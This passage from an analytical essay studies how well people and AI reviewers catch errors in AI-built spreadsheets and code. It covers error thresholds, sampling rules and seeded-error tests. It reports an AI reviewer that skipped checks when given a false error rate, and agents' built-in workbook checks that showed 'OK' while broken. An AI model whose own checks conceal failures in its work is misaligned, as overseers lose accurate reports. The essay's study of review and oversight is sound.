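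A reviewer who underestimates the error rate will never check for longer, or catch more errors, than one who knows it, as long as both weigh time against missed errors in the same way. This holds whatever the search formula, although the exact figures depend on it. Extra checking takes the same number of minutes whatever the reviewer believes, but the benefit they expect from it is proportional to the error rate they assume. If a longer check isn't worthwhile at one error rate, it therefore can't be worthwhile at a lower one.

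Reviewers may give missed errors less weight than they have in the model, because the time lost is usually someone else's. If a reviewer counts only 60 of the 600 minutes, their threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%, and they accept any draft with a lower chance of error without checking it. To an observer, this looks the same as trusting the AI too much. Making this reviewer answer for missed errors might lead them to check more drafts, even if telling them the true error rate would not.

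The model also assumes at most one error per draft and no false alarms, so it suits a short document better than a large workbook. It can still give a rough answer for a small spreadsheet. If reviewers find errors at the rate Panko's students did, *k* is about 45 minutes for 20 distinct formulas. With the other values unchanged, the threshold is 45/590, or 7.6%. If 2% of the formulas are wrong, the spreadsheet has a 33% chance of containing an error, so checking it is clearly worthwhile. Skipping the check would make sense only if the agent's error rate fell to about 0.4% of formulas.

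### How reviewers can learn the error rate

To use the threshold, a reviewer has to know how often the AI system makes errors, and a few good drafts are not enough to show that. If *n* drafts in a row are free of errors, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below the level at which so long a run would happen only 5% of the time. For a threshold of 0.85%, Lijo calculates that this takes 352 error-free drafts of the same kind, each thoroughly checked. The calculation assumes that the checks miss nothing. If they miss 40% of errors, finding none in 352 drafts is not enough to show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

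The answer also depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in medical consultation notes written by three AI products already in use. The share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the review standard was. One supplier advertised that its product captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it had counted only major or critical omissions as failures. A reviewer who takes such a figure as the overall error rate could easily be off by a factor of several, even if their reasoning is sound.

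### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. Each brief contained either no error or one seeded error, such as a figure from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up the correct figures in the companies' accounts, one line at a time, and the software counted the lookups.

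Under the instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, which saves time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it usually checked everything or nothing. At 2% it checked nothing in about three quarters of the briefs, and from 10% upwards it checked every figure.

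In the main test, 30% of the 40 drafts contained an error. A reviewer that knew this rate let no errors through. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures on average and missed nine of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of later damage.

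All of the harm came from the reviewer not looking up figures. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the brief, though comparing two numbers is easier than recognising a wrong formula. The reviewer was partly following its instructions, since at an error rate of 3% a full check takes more time than it saves. If Lijo had claimed a rate of 10%, the reviewer would probably have checked everything and missed nothing. But even at 3%, a single lookup would have been worthwhile. In another part of the experiment, one lookup caught 32% of errors, which at a 3% error rate saves nearly six minutes and takes three.

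In a third version, Lijo gave the same false 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. This hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error. Lijo's instruction cast doubt on the 3% but didn't give a better figure. The warnings in Mukhtar and colleagues' experiment did better, possibly because they appeared just as people were about to stop and stated that the tool missed errors.

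The experiment tested one model and no people, so it shows that the predicted effect can occur but not how strongly it affects human reviewers. The model was given an exact error rate and a price for each mistake, which few people receive. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors in 140 briefs, so Lijo could not check whether the reviewer handled natural errors like seeded ones.

### Reasons for less suspicion and for more

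An AI draft may look less suspicious to a reviewer than a person's draft with the same number of errors. People's spreadsheets often show signs of hesitation or fatigue, such as one odd formula in a row or a number typed over a calculation. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) argues that AI may reduce small slips but repeat a wrong formula everywhere it is used. Comparing a formula with its neighbours then won't reveal the error, as when the shop's cost of goods was wrong in both years.

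If that is right, planning errors make up a larger share of the errors agents leave for reviewers, and people already find planning errors harder to detect. The same work argues that AI lets people produce more spreadsheets faster while understanding their formulas less. It also cites research in which people with more confidence in AI reported or showed less critical thinking. That research found only a correlation, and the other claims are inferred from past spreadsheet failures. Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers miss consistent errors more often in agents' workbooks.

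Reviewers may also check a draft more closely if they know AI wrote it. Some people discount advice from a computer more heavily than the same advice from a person, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use of AI drafts in real clinics, and that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

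These studies measure how willing people are to use AI drafts, not how many errors they find in the ones they use. Low use doesn't show careful checking, because people may ignore a draft without reading it. Those who edit a draft may only shorten it or change the tone.

Readers also have to know that AI wrote a draft before they can distrust it for that reason, and this isn't always obvious. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Kaur and colleagues in which participants correctly identified 73% of AI replies but only 50% of replies by doctors. Researchers could easily test directly whether believed authorship affects error detection. Two groups would check the same workbook with the same seeded errors, one believing that a colleague had built it and the other that an agent had.

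Visible sources could help reviewers more reliably than distrust, because they make each check quicker. In Lijo's hypothetical example, linking every figure to its source cuts the average time to find an error from five minutes to two. For drafts with a 10% chance of error, the best checking time then falls from 12.3 minutes to 6.8, and the share of drafts that still contain an error after review falls from 0.85% to 0.34%. Review becomes both faster and more accurate, whereas a more accurate AI system alone would mainly make it faster. Lijo has not tested this prediction.

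Some research suggests that a source or explanation is useful if the reviewer can quickly compare it with the draft. Sabouri and colleagues cite experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when explanations made the answers easier to check. They also cite a study by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans from an AI agent easily misled people. A persuasive account of why the draft is right may only make the reviewer less suspicious.

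Marked changes have a similar limit. They save time when a reviewer already trusts the rest of a workbook, for instance because someone inspected last year's version. In a new workbook, everything is a change, and marking only some cells may have the same effect as SmellChecker's highlighting. As agents improve, reviewers would also see fewer errors, which could make them more likely to miss those that remain.

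Agents may also take away some of the practice that makes people good reviewers. In an experiment without AI, Carrasco (2016) found that junior auditors who had first prepared basic audit work caught more of the seeded mechanical errors in working papers than those who had only reviewed. If agents do the preparation, firms may need to have junior staff build some workbooks by hand to learn what can go wrong.

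## What sign-off is worth when agents produce many workbooks

A company whose agents build workbooks in large numbers can estimate how many errors will be left after review. The estimate needs the number of workbooks (*W*), the number of distinct formulas in each (*n*), the chance that a formula is wrong (*e*) and the reviewer's detection rate (*d*):

escaped errors = *W* × *n* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

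If errors fall at random, the share of workbooks with no error after review is

(1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^*n*

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 workbooks with 100 distinct formulas each, assuming that one reviewer finds 60% of the errors and a team of three finds 83%. The error rates are illustrative. A rate of 2% is realistic for people, and 0.2% is typical of thoroughly tested software.

| Error rate | No review | One reviewer | Team of three |
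|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 errors, 13% of workbooks error-free | 800 errors, 45% error-free | 340 errors, 71% error-free |
| 0.5% | 500 errors, 61% error-free | 200 errors, 82% error-free | 85 errors, 92% error-free |
| 0.2% | 200 errors, 82% error-free | 80 errors, 92% error-free | 34 errors, 97% error-free |

A reviewer who finds 60% of the errors has the same effect as an agent that makes 60% fewer. Reviewed workbooks from an agent with a 0.5% error rate therefore contain as many errors as unreviewed workbooks from an agent with a 0.2% rate. But if agents let a company produce more than 2.5 times as many workbooks at the same error rate, the reviewed workbooks will contain more errors in total than the smaller number of workbooks did without review.

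The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that someone repairs every reported error correctly. The 83% also comes from a small spreadsheet. According to Panko, teams that inspect software in industry usually find 60% to 80% of the errors. At that rate, 400 to 800 of the 2,000 errors would remain.

### How often agents' workbooks are wrong

No published study seems to report what share of distinct formulas agents get wrong. The closest measurements are of whole workbooks. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 agents on building financial models from scratch for 101 tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. A workbook counted as accurate only if its results were correct for every question asked about them. The best agent produced an accurate workbook 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45%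 of the time on the hardest tasks.

If errors fall at random and a share *s* of workbooks has none, the average number of errors per workbook is −ln(*s*). This gives 0.5 errors per workbook when 59% have none and 0.8 when 45% have none. With 100 distinct formulas per workbook, the error rates would be about 0.5% and 0.8%, so the middle row of the table is closest to current agents. With 300 distinct formulas, the rates would be about 0.2% and 0.3%.

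These rates are rough because the test checked answers, not formulas. A workbook also failed if the agent left an answer blank, which any reviewer would notice, or typed it in instead of calculating it. But a wrong formula can produce a right answer. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to add up four quarters of profit and used a range that was off by one quarter. The final answers were still right because the quarterly figures were so similar, but the same mistake might produce wrong answers with next year's figures.

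*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports results by cell, but these aren't cell error rates either. Its financial modelling tasks required agents to fill in or change an average of 1,165 cells. Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced by newer models, got 90% of these cells right and completed 34% of the tasks without any error. If each cell had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, practically no task would have been fully correct. Most of the wrong cells must therefore have been concentrated in certain workbooks, as happens when one mistake affects every cell calculated from it. By the same formula as before, 34% corresponds to about one independent mistake per workbook.

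The number of errors that escape review depends on the kind of error as well as how many there are. Poeltl and colleagues traced 44% of the inaccurate workbooks to misread instructions and 28% to a lack of professional judgement. One agent, for example, paid staff a full monthly salary twice a month. For the Claude and GPT agents, these two causes accounted for 85% of the inaccurate workbooks. Most of these are planning errors. Student inspectors found 48% of planning errors, compared with 69% of execution errors. If 85% of errors were planning errors, a reviewer with those rates would find 51% of all errors, and 245 of the 500 errors in the middle row would escape instead of 200.

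Agents also repeat mistakes from one workbook to the next. In one task, seven agents misread the same question and reported a company's share capital balance, 933.6 million, instead of the cash movement, 26.4 million. The formula for escaped errors still gives the right average if mistakes recur, but the errors come in batches. A company that uses one agent for 1,000 similar workbooks might have no errors of a certain kind or several hundred.

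Reviewers can't rely on the checks that agents build into their workbooks. Poeltl and colleagues found that these mostly compare the agent's figures with one another. Dozens of workbooks had an overall indicator that could show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it had broken. In one of them, the indicator counted cells containing the word "FAIL", so it missed a check that returned an Excel error instead. On harder tasks, the agents also wrote long, nested formulas that are difficult to review.

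### Hours of reading

At 100 distinct formulas an hour, one person would need 1,000 hours, or 25 full-time weeks, to read the 1,000 workbooks once. Three readers would need 3,000 hours in total. The rate of 100 an hour comes from software inspection and is probably too fast for formulas. The students in Panko's 1999 experiment read about 27 distinct formulas an hour. At that pace, one reading would take about 3,700 hours and three would take about 11,100.

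Dividing these hours by the number of errors found gives the price of each one. The lower figure in each cell is for 100 formulas an hour and the higher for 27:

| Error rate | One reader: hours per error found | Two more readers: hours per extra error found |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 to 3.1 | 4.3 to 16 |
| 0.5% | 3.3 to 12 | 17 to 64 |
| 0.2% | 8.3 to 31 | 43 to 161 |

The lower figures are too favourable because people who read faster find fewer errors. If a missed error takes ten hours to deal with later, one reader is clearly worthwhile at a 2% error rate. At 0.5%, whether one reader is worthwhile depends on reading pace, and adding two more takes more time than it saves. If an error in a workbook could take hundreds of hours to deal with, a team is worthwhile even at the lowest error rate.

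Review also limits how much time agents can save. Lijo points out that a task can't take less time than the person spends instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. He applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks. If an expert reviews every output, review time alone would keep GPT-5 from making the work more than 3.6 times faster, even if it never made a mistake.

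Suppose a workbook with 100 distinct formulas takes 20 hours to build by hand. One reader at the students' pace needs 3.7 hours to review it, so an agent can speed up the work by a factor of 5.4 at most. With three readers, the limit is 1.8. These figures somewhat understate the benefit of agents, because workbooks built by people need review too. But if a company never reviewed its own people's workbooks, careful review will use up much of the time that agents save.

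### What happened to code review when output grew

The best evidence on how organisations handle this extra load comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. It counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked staff to use AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

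The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
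| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers' written criticism therefore did not grow with the amount of code. These figures don't show how many changes went unread, because a reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment.

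The quality measures stayed roughly level. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that such measures miss many defects, as well as code that is hard to maintain.

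Automated review may have made up for part of the lost human review. Suppose that a human reviewer finds 60% of the errors in a change. The fall in human review from 89% to 68% of changes would raise the share of errors that escape from 47% to 59%. With 3.1 times as many changes, almost four times as many errors would escape. If AI reviewers also found a third of the errors, independently of which ones the human reviewers found, the share that escaped would be no higher than before, but the total would still roughly triple because there were more changes. He and colleagues didn't measure either detection rate, so this is only an illustration.

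Studies of public code repositories find that many changes go unreviewed, but they differ on how much AI contributes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users of AI may account for it.

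*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Even before they had such agents, their work was reviewed less than other people's.

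AI-written code may take more effort to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes at their company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

As in these findings, reviewers' time will probably grow more slowly than agents' output of workbooks, so reviewers won't be able to check everything as thoroughly. The findings are a poor guide to how many errors would go uncaught, because programmers have safeguards that most spreadsheet users lack. Automated tests can catch a faulty change that a reviewer approves, and a record of every change makes it easy to undo. A pull request also shows reviewers exactly what changed, while they have to read a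 new workbook in full.

People at this company initially reviewed nearly nine in ten code changes. In contrast, Panko reports that studies since the 1980s have found that people rarely inspect spreadsheets in detail. Many companies therefore have little workbook review to lose, and probably no records that would show a decline. The company that He and colleagues studied was also unusually keen on AI and placed no limit on its use, so the load on reviewers may have grown faster there than elsewhere.

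### Choosing which workbooks to read

A company that can't read all its workbooks has to decide whether to read many once or a few several times. Suppose it has 300 hours, a reader needs one hour per workbook, and the error rate is 2%. Suppose also that the 100 most important workbooks account for 80% of the expected losses because errors in them cost so much, while the next 200 account for 10% and the remaining 700 for the last 10%.

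| Use of 300 hours | Errors found, out of 2,000 | Expected losses avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One reader for 300 workbooks chosen at random | 360 | 18% |
| One reader for the 300 most important workbooks | 360 | 54% |
| Three readers for the 100 most important workbooks | 166 | 66% |

The team finds fewer than half as many errors as the single readers but prevents the most loss. That advantage depends on how concentrated the losses are. If the expected loss from the next 200 workbooks is more than about 38% of that from the top 100, it is better to use single readers for all 300.

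It is harder to know which workbooks are important. Several companies told Panko informally that their financial reporting relied on webs of at least 100 spreadsheets, with people moving figures between them by hand. A minor workbook can supply the exchange rate or headcount for an important one. The company should start from the figures it publishes or bases decisions on and trace them back to every workbook that contributes to them.

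For most workbooks, adding a second reader is a better use of time than adding a third. If the two readers work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough minimum for the number of errors neither found. Panko notes that none of the published inspections of working spreadsheets had several people report separately, so nobody could make this estimate for those spreadsheets.

### Random samples and the 3/*q* rule

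Reading a random sample removes few errors, but it shows how common errors are in the workbooks that nobody reads. The figure of 352 error-free drafts in Lijo's example comes from a general rule. If a share *q* of an agent's workbooks contains an error, *k* randomly chosen ones are all error-free with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. For 95% confidence that the true share is below *q*, this must be at most 5%, so

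*k* ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − *q*)

ln 20 is about 3, and −ln(1 − *q*) is close to *q* when *q* is small. The company therefore needs about 3/*q* error-free workbooks in a row.

If the person who audits the sample notices only 60% of faulty workbooks, *q* becomes 0.6*q* in the formula and the sample has to be larger:

| Share of faulty workbooks to rule out | Clean audits needed if auditors miss nothing | Clean audits needed if they notice 60% |
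|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The required sample hardly depends on how many workbooks the company has, provided it has many more than it samples. For a batch of only 1,000, the sample can be slightly smaller, and about 260 perfect audits are enough to claim that fewer than 1% of the workbooks are faulty.

Teams are a poor choice for auditing a sample of workbooks. If a team of three notices 83% of faulty workbooks, it needs 360 clean audits to rule out a 1% fault rate, which takes 1,080 readings. Single readers need only 498 readings, one per workbook. The larger sample makes up for what each reader misses, but only if the company has a good estimate of the reader's detection rate. Neither method can rule out errors that no reader would recognise, such as a cost that the workbook leaves out.

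Current agents would fail this test almost immediately. On tasks of at least medium difficulty in *MBABench-2.0*, 41% of the best agent's workbooks were faulty. At that rate, the chance of five in a row being right is only 7%. The sample is then more useful for estimating the share of faulty workbooks. If a reader finds errors in 30 of 100 randomly chosen workbooks, this reader would probably find errors in 21% to 39% of all the workbooks. If each faulty workbook has one error and the reader notices 60% of these errors, the true share of faulty workbooks is probably between 35% and 65%.

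A company can also sample formulas instead of workbooks. To show that fewer than 0.2% of formulas are wrong, a reader needs to check about 1,500 without finding an error, or about 2,500 if the reader notices only 60% of errors. At 100 formulas an hour, that takes 15 to 25 hours. The formulas should come from many different workbooks, because errors cluster. But even at an error rate of 0.2%, 18% of workbooks with 100 distinct formulas would contain an error, and sampling formulas can't reveal that a formula is missing.

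Sampling helps most when an agent repeats a mistake. Suppose the same misreading affects 10% of the 1,000 workbooks and a reader notices it 60% of the time. In a random sample of 50 workbooks, the reader has a 95% chance of noticing it at least once. The company can then search for that mistake in the rest and correct all 100 cases. People who build workbooks by hand also repeat mistakes, but rarely in so many files at once.

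A sample's result applies only to the agent and type of work sampled. A clean record on expense reports is weak evidence of accuracy on company valuations, and a new version of the agent's AI model may make different mistakes. Since AI companies release new models every few months, a long series of clean audits could be out of date before it is complete.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

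All these calculations need a detection rate, and few companies know theirs. A company can measure its rate by running a seeded-error experiment on copies of its workbooks. It must return to the original or remove every planted error before anyone relies on a workbook's figures.

A few planted errors aren't enough to measure how well a reviewer finds errors. If a reviewer finds 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. To get enough data, a company will usually have to combine several months of results, or combine results from several reviewers and accept that it can't compare them individually.

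The planted errors add little reading time because they go into workbooks that the reviewer would read anyway. They can also help reviewers by giving them feedback and making errors less rare. They also show how far approvals without comment can be trusted. A reviewer who approves ten workbooks without comment, when each contains an obvious planted error, probably didn't read them.

Planted errors may make reviewers look better than they are. Poeltl and colleagues saw this with the AI system that graded their agents' workbooks. When they planted clear violations of their quality standards in correct workbooks, the system missed 3.4% of them. On 12 real agent-built workbooks that experts also graded, it missed 11.1% of the violations, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

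Many of those standards concern layout and documentation, so the figures are not detection rates for wrong formulas. They also come from an AI grader, but that grader missed natural violations more than three times as often as planted ones. A company can reduce the problem by collecting real mistakes its agents made and planting them in other workbooks. But it can collect only the mistakes somebody noticed, so a reviewer's score is best treated as an upper limit.

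### The case for sign-off

Sign-off has purposes other than finding errors, most obviously making somebody responsible. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess whether they have effective controls over their financial reporting, and outside auditors must agree or disagree with the assessment. Panko cites an analysis of 899 cases in which companies' share prices fell by an average of 4% after they disclosed a serious weakness in these controls. In another analysis, the chief financial officer had left within three months in more than 60% of the cases reported in 2004.

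These figures suggest that executives have good reason to care about controls, though they don't show that the disclosures caused the departures or that spreadsheets were to blame. When a person is responsible for a workbook, a client or employee also has someone to ask for an explanation or a correction, which an agent can't provide in the same way.

There is much less evidence that responsibility improves the review itself. Peer reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more flaws than others, though they risked little by signing. In experiments on data errors, incentives did change how well people detected them. An executive with a lot to lose may therefore demand better reviews. But an executive who signs 1,000 workbooks a month can't have read them all, so the signature is a promise that the company's review process works. The executive needs samples and measured detection rates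 to know whether it does.

Many errors are also too small to matter, so 800 escaped errors may be less serious than they sound. The evidence on this is inconsistent. Two heads of UK spreadsheet auditing practices independently gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5% of the spreadsheets they audit contain a serious error, which one of them called a "show stopper". At that rate, 50 of the 1,000 workbooks would contain such an error. If each of the 50 had exactly one, a reviewer who finds 60% of them would miss 20, and a team that finds 83% would miss eight or nine.

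Other auditors found important errors far more often. Coopers & Lybrand counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if an error changed a final result by at least 5%, a common threshold for a material error in accounting. In 1997 it reported such errors in 91% of the spreadsheets it examined. KPMG counted only errors that would matter to a decision-maker and also found them in 91%. These studies covered just 23 and 22 spreadsheets, and clients may send auditors the models that worry them most. Still, rates of 5% and 91% are so far apart that a company shouldn't assume its own errors are mostly harmless. It can check by correcting the errors in a sample of workbooks and recording how much the main results change.

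The strongest argument for a human reviewer is that someone who knows the business may catch the errors that cost the most. In one *MBABench-2.0* task, an agent let the share of customers who used a product grow past 100%, which made the market look about 50 times too large. Someone who knows the market would probably question that result. Another agent compared a profit figure that included other income with a budget figure that excluded it, which someone who had worked on the budget might notice.

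Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 errors are costly, and that an experienced reviewer finds 80% of these but only 58% of the others. The reviewer still finds about 60% of all errors and misses about 800, but only 40 of the missed errors are costly. If the reviewer found both kinds equally often, 80 costly errors would escape. The total number of missed errors would then understate the value of the review.

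Experiments support part of this argument. Accountants found more of the accounting errors than students did, and auditors found more errors when the client belonged to an industry they specialised in. But those experiments didn't test whether people find the most expensive errors. Ricketts's participants rarely noticed figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, although they had little outside information to check the figures against. A company could test its own reviewers by planting some errors that change an important result and others that don't, then comparing how many of each they find.
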